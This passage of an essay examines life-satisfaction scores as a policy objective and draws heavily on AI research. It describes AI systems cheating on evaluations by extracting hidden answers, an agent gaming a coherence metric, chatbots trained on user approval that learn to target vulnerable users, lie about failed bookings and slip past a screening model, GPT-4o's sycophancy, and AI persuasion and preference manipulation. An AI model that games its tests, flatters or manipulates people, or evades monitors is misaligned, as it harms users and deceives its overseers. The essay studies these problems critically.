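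Supporters of life satisfaction can fairly reply that a question about someone's whole life omits far less than a list of clinic statistics does. But people's answers can only reflect what they know. If the city stops inspecting its reservoirs, nobody's answer changes until the water makes people ill. People who live elsewhere or haven't been born yet don't answer at all.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective by means that defeat its purpose. One might hope to find a simplified score that rules this out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a score an unhackable proxy, meaning that it never ranks two courses of action in the opposite order to the true objective.

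The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but not if it can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, for certain, scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 90% scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

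Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a system can choose among all possible policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true objective does or treat them all as equal. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, some informative unhackable proxy always exists. But their proof constructs that proxy from the true objective, which designers of a proxy don't have.

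The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable. A dishwashing robot's score would count as hackable if it gave no credit for solving climate change, which the robot was never likely to do. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use a more practical standard. They consider a proxy that is correlated with the true objective under some baseline policy, and define reward hacking as optimising that proxy and doing worse on the true objective than the baseline. For the city, the baseline could be last year's budget. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, its method of correcting a proxy with feedback rules out hacking in this sense.

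### What happens in AI systems

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports how far researchers at OpenAI could optimise a proxy before it failed. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a large AI model in place of human judges. They trained smaller models to predict the large model's scores and used those predictions as the proxy. They then optimised a chatbot against the proxy and checked how the large model scored the results.

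When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from where it started. The true score is highest at d = α/2β and back where it began at α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, it peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain has gone when d reaches 5. Larger proxy models and more data delayed the decline.

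The chatbots in that study belonged to the GPT-3 family and are long out of date. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with newer models and asked how much the amount of data matters. They find that the gain can't grow faster than roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log M)),

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K limits how far the chatbot may move (it corresponds to Gao's d squared). Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. More data helps, but very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

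The formula fitted the results well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, though another AI model again supplied the judgements. The theory also treats the value of each possible answer as independent of the others. A city could probably learn faster than the theory predicts, because finding that longer clinic hours help in the north is some evidence that they would help in the south. Even so, asking twice as many residents would not make it safe to search twice as many policies.

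Recent AI agents also find ways to score well that their designers never intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

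The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that it is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. But the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from a decision about what counts as a legitimate success. The city would face such decisions whenever a department's score jumped, and it would have no source code to inspect.

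### A government that controls its own index

Politicians also have reasons to interfere with a satisfaction score. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued this in a series of papers on happiness policy. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, develop the point by asking what a government would do if voters judged it by a single happiness index. It might reduce unemployment, which does make people happier. But it would also have cheaper options:

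- run the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day;
- leave out groups with low scores, such as prisoners, immigrants or people with mental illnesses;
- send reminders only to people who are likely to give high scores;
- discard very low answers as not serious;
- replace the index with a more flattering one;
- invent answers.

They even consider handing out a happiness pill, which would change the people instead of the score.

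Some of these tricks would raise the city's score far more than good policy would. Suppose average life satisfaction is 7, and the city stops surveying the 5% of residents whose average is 4. The city's average rises to about 7.16 at no cost. That increase is about 40 times the gain from the new bus network.

Frey and Gallus support their case with examples from economic statistics. At one point Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when the true rate was reportedly close to 24%, and the European Commission found deliberate misreporting in Greece's deficit figures. They expect more manipulation of a happiness index, because it would concentrate attention on one number and because happiness, unlike inflation, can't be checked against prices. The prediction is reasonable, but it assumes that voters would ignore everything else they know about a government. Voters with free newspapers and several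 parties to choose from probably wouldn't, and the remedy Frey and Gallus propose depends on that competition.

Handing the job to software wouldn't remove the problem. Even without an election to win, software that can choose when to send the questionnaire may settle on sunny days because the answers are higher then. The politicians who set its rules would also still have an electoral reason to want high scores.

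Citizens can manipulate the index too. Frey and Gallus give the example of left-wing people under a right-wing government who understate their happiness to avoid helping it. In the imaginary city, a resident in the daily sample of 2,000 who answers 0 instead of 7 lowers that day's average by 0.0035 points, which nearly cancels the effect of the buses. If a tenth of the sample lowered their answers by 2 points in protest, the average would fall by 0.2. The mayor's supporters might overstate their satisfaction, but the two distortions would cancel only by coincidence. Many people may answer honestly out of habit, but it is hard to know how many until something important depends on the answers.

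### Patients, students and ambulances

Human institutions offer better evidence than thought experiments, although each study tests a different part of the argument.

In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Joshua Fenton and colleagues followed nearly 52,000 American adults who had rated how well their doctors listened, explained things and treated them. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 8% lower odds of visiting an emergency department the following year, but 12% higher odds of a hospital stay and about 9% higher spending on health care. Among the roughly 36,000 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying during the follow-up.

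The study does not show that pleasing patients kills them. The researchers adjusted for age, income, chronic illness, self-rated health and earlier spending, but nobody randomly assigned people to doctors who would satisfy them. People who are seriously ill in ways that a survey misses may see their doctors more often, come to like them more and still die sooner.

Other studies are more favourable. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites work by Boulding and colleagues linking satisfaction with hospital care to fewer readmissions within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Tsai and colleagues found that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher ratings. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*,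 a national study of 10,157 adults, found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied with their care, as were people who spent more on it.

Satisfaction with care is only sometimes associated with good health. These results don't show what happens when satisfaction becomes a target. That question matters in practice because Medicare now pays hospitals more for higher patient ratings.

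Scott Carrell and James West used a stronger design in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010). They studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to teachers in compulsory courses and gives everyone in a course the same exams. Teachers whose students did well in an introductory course tended to receive high ratings, but students of highly rated teachers tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. Students of less experienced teachers did better in the introductory course but worse in the later ones than students of more experienced teachers.

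Carrell and West suggest that some teachers prepare students for the exam while others teach them to understand the subject, but they couldn't observe this directly. The effects were small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised marks in the introductory course by about 0.05 standard deviations. The clearest results come from mathematics and science at one military academy, so they may not apply to subjects such as poetry. Still, a dean who promoted teachers by their ratings would have slightly favoured those whose students did worse in later courses. Switching to exam marks wouldn't have helped, because marks in the first course were misleading in the same way.

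The best-known case of real targets with serious consequences is the English health service in the early 2000s. The government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) report large improvements in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

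They also describe extensive gaming. Some ambulances waited outside hospitals with patients on board, because the four-hour clock started only when the patient went in. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 people lost some of their sight as a result. Like diagnosis and prevention in the clinic example, these follow-up appointments were care that patients needed but that didn't count towards the target.

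Bevan and Hood relied mainly on official reports and inspections, which can show that gaming happened but not how common it was. Nobody had audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. Carol Propper and colleagues later compared England with Scotland, which didn't use the same targets, and found that waiting times fell in England without apparent harm to other aspects of care. The targets probably did more good than the anecdotes suggest, even if some patients lost their sight because of them. A satisfaction target would be harder to police, because contentment is harder to audit than a time in minutes.

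### Machines trained on smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something close to a satisfaction target for superintelligent machines. A simple machine would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what it had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

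Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a recogniser trained on photographs of smiling people might also respond to microscopic pictures of smiling faces. A machine whose goal was to trigger the recogniser would appear to work well while it was too weak to make such pictures in large numbers, but a superintelligent one might fill the galaxy with them.

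Hibbard had already replied to a draft. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that no such recogniser would mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He thought Yudkowsky was assuming an absurdly poor version of the idea. In 2011, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligent machine would know the difference between a person and a picture, but said that this knowledge would not change its behaviour if its objective rewarded both.

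Hibbard was right that machines would become much better at reading faces, and the tiny pictures were never meant as a forecast. But accuracy on ordinary faces doesn't show that the score is a safe target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one with a known limit across every available policy. The second kind would be fairly safe. If a score is never wrong by more than ε, the policy with the highest score can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. With a limit of 0.1 points, the city would lose at most 0.2 points.

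Hibbard's reply works only if the recogniser stays accurate on whatever the machine can make. Testing it on a million photographs doesn't establish this, because a powerful optimiser may produce things that appear in none of them. The problem was easier in Dubai's 2019 trial of facial recognition, which involved no superintelligence, but a clerk can still learn to make customers smile at the camera without improving the service.

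### When a proxy is still worth optimising

Defenders of satisfaction scores can accept all of this and still point out that every goal needs proxies. A city that abolished its survey would rely on something else, such as complaints, newspaper headlines, economic growth or the mayor's impressions. People can game all of these too, and few count everyone equally. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) similarly treats metrics as useful for measuring systems and motivating people, even though some of their flaws are unavoidable.

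One common remedy is to use more than one measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends combining several metrics with qualitative accounts, such as what patients say about a ward in their own words. This makes the scores harder to game, because a trick that raises one may lower another. But adding measures doesn't always produce a good result. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to sort items into a useful hierarchy and raised its coherence score by making ever smaller groups, until many contained a single item. Its designers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs, the agent never met all three of its usability criteria at once, which suggested that the criteria conflicted.

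A second remedy is to optimise gently and keep correcting the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system can reliably improve welfare if its objective covers whatever matters most at the moment, the system wastes nothing, and people revise the objective before conditions change too much. In the clinics, speed and courtesy were the right things to reward at first, when both were at 1. Once all four attributes reached 5, another unit of speed was worth no more than the diagnosis or prevention it displaced. A city that stopped there would have kept welfare at 20, the highest level its resources allowed.

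To stop there, the city needs to notice that diagnosis and prevention are falling, even though its score doesn't include them. Someone has to look at patients' records, talk to doctors and have the authority to change the objective. The system must also change the clinics slowly enough for people to detect the effects. Worse prevention may take years to show up as illness, so daily budget changes would be far too fast.

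Optimising a proxy is therefore most defensible when the effects are large and appear quickly, the options are few and familiar, and the people who collect the answers gain nothing from a high score. The city's trial of counselling comes close to meeting these conditions, because it tests a single familiar service with a large expected effect. If the counsellors' pay doesn't depend on the result and someone independent asks the questions, a high score gives the city good reason to fund the service.

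## What if the system can change what people want?

Independent interviewers can stop a department from faking its satisfaction scores, but not from raising them by changing what residents want. Residents who learn to ask for less will truthfully report more satisfaction.

Suppose a city with the same software has very dirty air and an average life satisfaction of 3. Fitting filters to the factories would clean the air and raise satisfaction to 8, even after the taxes to pay for them. A publicity campaign that taught residents not to mind the dirt would raise it to 9. But the air would stay dirty, so anyone who kept today's preferences would still rate life there at 3. Suppose also that residents who had been through the campaign would rate life with the filters at only 7, because they would resent paying to fix something that no longer bothered them.

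| | By residents' present preferences | By their preferences after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty air | 3 | 9 |
| Clean air, with higher taxes | 8 | 7 |

The filters do better in the first column and the campaign does better in the second. A perfect measure of satisfaction would confirm the numbers, but the city would still have to decide which column to use. This problem differs from that of the clinics that rushed their patients, where a better measure would have revealed the harm.

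Preference manipulation is the usual name for the worrying case, in which a system changes what people want by bypassing their judgement, so that they become easier to satisfy. Not every change in what people want is manipulation, and some changes happen without anybody planning them.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have changed to fit what a person can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so if we ask only whether he has what he wants, he is no worse off without them. Elster concluded that we can't justify a distribution of goods by pointing out that it satisfies people's wants if it has also shaped those wants.

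Elster didn't object to every way people adjust their wants. A Stoic deliberately trains herself to want less, whereas the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour doesn't notice that he has changed his mind. People also learn from experience, so someone who has lived in both a village and a city may come to prefer the city, and moving back to the village won't undo that. People who dismiss an option because they can't have it tend to want it again once it is available, so one rough test is to offer them the option and see whether they do.

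The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He cited a health survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, even though widows there tended to be worse fed and less well cared for. A government that allocated doctors by reported satisfaction with health would have sent them to the men. Sen argued that learning to be content with very little doesn't make people less deserving of help.

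The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in southern India who apparently felt no anger about their lack of reliable clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as something they could change. The programme probably made them less satisfied at first, so a system maximising satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel it. Nussbaum and Amartya Sen both conclude that satisfaction alone can't show whether a society is just.

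The people in these cases may not really have been content. The Singur widows may have been unhappy about their health but unwilling to complain to an interviewer, in which case the survey missed their unhappiness. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, discusses a starker example, the claim by defenders of American slavery that slaves were happy. He cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook also argues that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy. If that were so, a good enough measure would detect their unhappiness, and someone who cared only about satisfaction would still have reason to condemn slavery. Elster and Sen have a harder case in mind, where people in bad conditions really are content.

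### Who may overrule a contented person?

Critics reply that this argument is paternalistic, because officials who may discount wants they consider adaptive can dismiss almost anything people tell them. The philosopher Uma Narayan, writing about women in a secluded religious community in Delhi, argued that they often know exactly what they are giving up and are striking the best bargain available to them, so an official who treats them as dupes misunderstands them.

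Fitting one's wants to one's options can also be sensible. If a 30-year-old gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to love coaching, few people would tell him that his contentment doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that what matters is how the person judges them on reflection.

Supporters of life satisfaction can also point to the first city's counselling service, which helps people partly by changing how they see their lives. A ban on lowering expectations would rule out much of the help available for grief and chronic pain. But the clients choose counselling, and nobody offers it in place of a cure. In the polluted city, by contrast, the filters are available and the software chooses the campaign because it scores one point higher.

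The charge of paternalism is much weaker when a government offers people something they can refuse than when it forces on them something they say they don't want. Sending a doctor to Singur would have overruled nobody, because any widow who was content with her health could have turned the doctor away. But a program maximising satisfaction is unlikely to make the offer, because the widows already score well.

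### Why ordinary objectives reward influence

Most AI training assumes that people have one fixed set of preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. They write a person's evaluation of events as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The polluted city is an example.

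A natural objective is to add up people's satisfaction as they feel it at the time:

U = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the city in year t, aₜ is what the software does, and θₜ is the residents' state of mind that year. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it.

Suppose the filters work at once, while the campaign takes a year, during which satisfaction stays at 3. Over H years the filters produce 8H points and the campaign produces 3 + 9(H − 1), or 9H − 6. The two tie at six years. A program that plans four years ahead chooses the filters, by 32 points to 30, and one that plans ten years ahead chooses the campaign, by 84 to 80. The designers of the ten-year program asked only for satisfaction, but it chooses to change people's minds because that produces more satisfaction over ten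 years.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which people have two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If people's long-run average satisfaction is higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence them.

Planning over shorter periods doesn't reliably help. A misleading headline wins the next click but later loses a website its readers' trust, so a short-sighted system will use one where a far-sighted system would not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. A city that planned only one year ahead would avoid the slow campaign to change what people want, but it would also fail to build sewers and other projects whose benefits take longer to arrive.

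The problem gets worse if we instead judge everything by the preferences people end up with, on the grounds that people often know better in hindsight. The campaign then wins even over a single year, because residents who have stopped minding the dirt will look back on that year and give it a 9. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles standard RLHF, because raters judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

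Judging everything by the preferences people start with rules out the campaign, but it also ignores people who change their minds for good reasons. If the residents were resigned to dirty air when the software was switched on, it would leave the air dirty even after they read about the damage to their lungs and began to object. Starting preferences can also trap people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

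Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The other five have costs too:

| Objective | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Use the preferences people would have had without the system | If residents would have grown resigned anyway, dirty air scores well |
| Constrained real-time | Add up satisfaction as people feel it, but let preferences develop as they would have without the system | Living with clean air may change what people want, so even the filters may break the rule |
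| Myopic | Consider only the next step | Quick tricks still pay, and slow improvements don't |
| Privileged | Use the one set of preferences that the designers judge correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every set of preferences people might come to have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing | Often nothing passes except doing nothing |

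The last of these is the most cautious, and the researchers proposed it themselves. In the polluted city it would forbid the filters, because residents who had been through the campaign would give clean air 7 and dirty air 9. This applies even if the software never runs the campaign, as long as it could. The rule would also forbid the campaign if it cost residents anything, so the city would keep its dirty air and its score of 3.

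This analysis already assumes that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so better data would not remove the difficulty. It also depends on a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is difficult to give for a government. A city that does not regulate its factories has still made a decision about air quality, and its schools shape what people want even if it runs no campaign to influence them.

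Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe situations that call for opposite answers. Suppose satisfaction among a city's long-standing residents is 3 because families of another religion have moved in. Driving the newcomers out would raise it to 8, and a campaign for tolerance would raise it to 9. Most people who preferred the filters to the first campaign will prefer the tolerance campaign to the expulsions. A program that uses only these scores can't get both cases right.

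### Manipulation as an externality

Economists might hope to treat manipulation as an externality, which is an effect on other people that prices don't reflect. The standard remedy for an externality, such as smoke from a factory, is to tax it. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) explores what happens when the effect is a change in someone's preferences.

Perrier starts from the theorem in welfare economics that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then leaving people to trade. He lists seven conditions that the standard argument for this theorem would need in an economy containing superintelligent AI. One is that, after people receive the money and before they spend it, nobody interferes with how they form their preferences.

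Suppose a government gives a family £2,000 because they want to insulate their cold house. Before they spend it, a retailer's AI agent persuades them that they would rather have a large television. They buy one and are pleased with it, so the money was well spent according to their new preferences, though it was wasted according to their old ones. The government's plan has failed, even though the family bought the television voluntarily.

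Factory smoke doesn't change how much people dislike smoke, so an economist can value the damage by asking what they would pay to avoid it. Manipulation changes the preferences the economist would use to value the damage. This is a good reason to think a tax on manipulation would work less well than a legal right not to be manipulated. Perrier also argues that prices and transfers can't replace some rights to autonomy.

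His definition exempts changes that come from public information or from a person's own "admissible learning". That exemption is reasonable, but he doesn't say what makes learning admissible, which is what the city would most need to know. The paper is also purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence of how often AI agents will do this or how well.

### What chatbots have learned to do

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took small language models that companies had already trained to be safe and trained them further to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models.

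In one set-up, a user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it in the short term, and so rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. This experiment is the most similar to the clean-air campaign, because the chatbot raised its score by changing what the users did and felt. The researchers admit that the set-up was unrealistic.

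In another experiment, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist, and only 2% of them would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than before the training. In a city of 500,000 people, 2% is 10,000, and the average satisfaction score could still rise under a program that harmed them while pleasing everyone else.

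The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples barely improved the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues had another model screen out bad conversations before training, which helped in some cases. But in a test where a chatbot had learned to lie about failed flight bookings, the screening stopped the lies and the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

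The users in these experiments were all simulated, and the researchers had written some of them to be vulnerable. The experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would do so.

A milder version of this reached millions of users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together with other changes this probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

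Before the release, the update did well in most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly went against OpenAI's published rules for its models.

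As far as anyone knows, users sincerely liked the answers they rated highly, just as the residents of the polluted city would sincerely like not minding the dirt. But the episode shows only that a company chose a worse product because users approved of it. OpenAI's account doesn't measure whether the update changed anyone's goals or made anyone worse off.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two studies with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A program trained on these ratings would learn to flatter, and the ratings would not include the views of the other person in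 the quarrel.

It isn't obvious how far any of this applies to governments. The imaginary city asks residents about their lives as a whole, not about the last message it sent, and a compliment that earns a thumbs-up may do nothing for someone's view of their life a week later. But a dissatisfied customer can switch chatbots much more easily than a resident can switch governments. OpenAI's critics could also try the product themselves and complain in public within days, while a campaign that influenced each resident slowly and in a different way would be harder to notice.

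### How well can AI change minds?

The software would also need to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again.

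The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional fundraisers 6.9, and a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Further coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve their results.

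The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

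The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, the fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These results make the clean-air campaign look harder than the example assumed. It has to raise life satisfaction by 6 points out of 10 and keep it there, whereas a conversation of around 14 minutes left a change of about 2 points out of 100 in opinions about policy. Someone who coughs every morning is also reminded daily that the air is dirty, and people get no such reminder about tax policy. But the participants weren't living with a system that talked to them every day for years, knew their history and could test which messages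 worked on them. Nobody has run that experiment, so the effect could plausibly be lasting or negligible. The participants were also paid volunteers, while real residents could ignore the messages or hear from an opposition party with an equally persuasive AI system.

### Education, persuasion and manipulation

A government can't avoid the problem by leaving preferences alone. Schools give children new interests, anti-smoking campaigns have made people want fewer cigarettes, and many governments try to reduce racial prejudice. If changing what people want were always wrong, these would be wrong too. We need a way to distinguish them from the clean-air campaign, and proposals for doing so mostly rely on endorsement, transparency or respect for people's reasoning.

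A change in someone's preferences may be acceptable if the person endorses it on reflection. Krook draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes can welcome a campaign that helps her stop wanting them. The city could ask residents whether they would like to stop minding the dirty air, but most would presumably ask for filters instead. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't yet express such wishes directly, and they suggest that letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences could improve it.

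It is hard to decide when to ask people whether they approve of a change in their preferences. If residents must approve beforehand, a seven-year-old who hates reading can veto his own education. If it is enough that they approve afterwards, any successful brainwashing passes. A better test is to ask people who know how their preferences changed and have tried the alternative. The city could pay 1,000 residents who have been through the campaign to spend a month somewhere with clean air, tell them how the campaign worked, and ask again. If most of them now want the filters, the campaign has only taught them to dismiss what they couldn't have. This test would be useful, but it is slow, and other effects of a month away from home could also change their answers.

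Transparency is easier to check. A health department can print the purpose of its anti-smoking campaign on every packet, but the city would find it hard to announce that it wants residents to stop minding the polluted air because this scores one point more than cleaning it. Secrecy is therefore a good warning sign, but openness doesn't always weaken the influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, and a frightening film can still frighten people who know why the government made it.

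*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the third standard together with transparency. It defines rational persuasion as openly giving people relevant facts and sound reasons, so that they change their minds only if the case survives their own scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails or leads to a good decision. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

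Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using topics from public policy, finance and health. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them, and a third read information cards. In the public policy conversations, the first model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but the first wasn't measurably more persuasive than the second.

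Manipulation is hard to detect from its results, because an honest argument and a dishonest one may change people's minds equally. Counting manipulative tactics isn't enough either. A count could flag an accurate warning about lung cancer because it appeals to fear, and could miss a series of 37 claims made in 15 minutes, which contains no threats but leaves little time to check any of them.

Respect for reasoning still seems the best of the three standards, because it explains why the two campaigns with identical scores deserve different answers. The campaign for tolerance can succeed by telling people true things about their neighbours, while the clean-air campaign has to distract residents from what they are breathing. The standard also fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so that a preference is only as sound as the reasons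 behind it.

But the standard can't be applied using satisfaction data alone. Suppose the factories' smoke merely smells bad, and residents wrongly believe it is poisoning them. A campaign that explained this would be education, and raising satisfaction to 9 without spending anything on filters would be a real success. If the smoke does cause disease, the same campaign would be deceiving residents. The city needs chemists and doctors to tell the two cases apart, but its satisfaction objective gives it no reason to listen to them.

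Someone also has to enforce the standard. The screening model in the flight-booking experiment stopped the lies but missed the subtler steering, so another AI system may not be a reliable judge. A simpler safeguard is to forbid any system that is scored on satisfaction from writing to residents. That would have prevented the campaign, but the software could still change what people ask for in other ways, such as by cutting the budget of the office that publishes the pollution readings.

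## Is minimising discontent a safer goal?

A government wary of maximising satisfaction could instead leave contented residents alone and work only on whatever makes people miserable.

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for minimising discontent in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that someone in pain has a claim on our help, but that someone who is doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. He therefore wanted to replace the goal of the greatest happiness with that of the least avoidable suffering for all. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain, which would rule out ruining one resident to please 499,999 others very slightly.

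Popper also had a political argument. People disagree about the ideal society, and a ruler who is certain of the answer will be tempted to silence anyone who objects. People agree more easily that hunger, disease and unemployment are bad. Residents could disagree about whether an opera house or a stadium would make them happier and still agree that nobody should sleep outside in January, though they may not agree on who should pay. Popper's point also fits the evidence on measurement, since satisfaction surveys are much better at finding large, lasting harms than at ranking small improvements.

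*The misery equation* (Dolan, 2024) gives a modern version. Dolan, a behavioural scientist, argues that governments should try to reduce misery as much as possible, especially for the worst-off. They would still maximise WELLBYs, but give extra weight to people who have the worst experiences of life or the shortest life expectancies. In the earlier example, the bus network produced 3,970 WELLBYs and the counselling service 1,985. If the counselling clients are miserable and their gains count three times, the service scores 5,955 and beats the buses in total as well as per pound. Dolan leaves society to choose the weights.

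A purely negative goal is different, because it gives no credit at all for making contented people happier. The city could set a threshold of 5 for life satisfaction and add up how far people fall below it:

D = Σᵢ max(0, 5 − Sᵢ),

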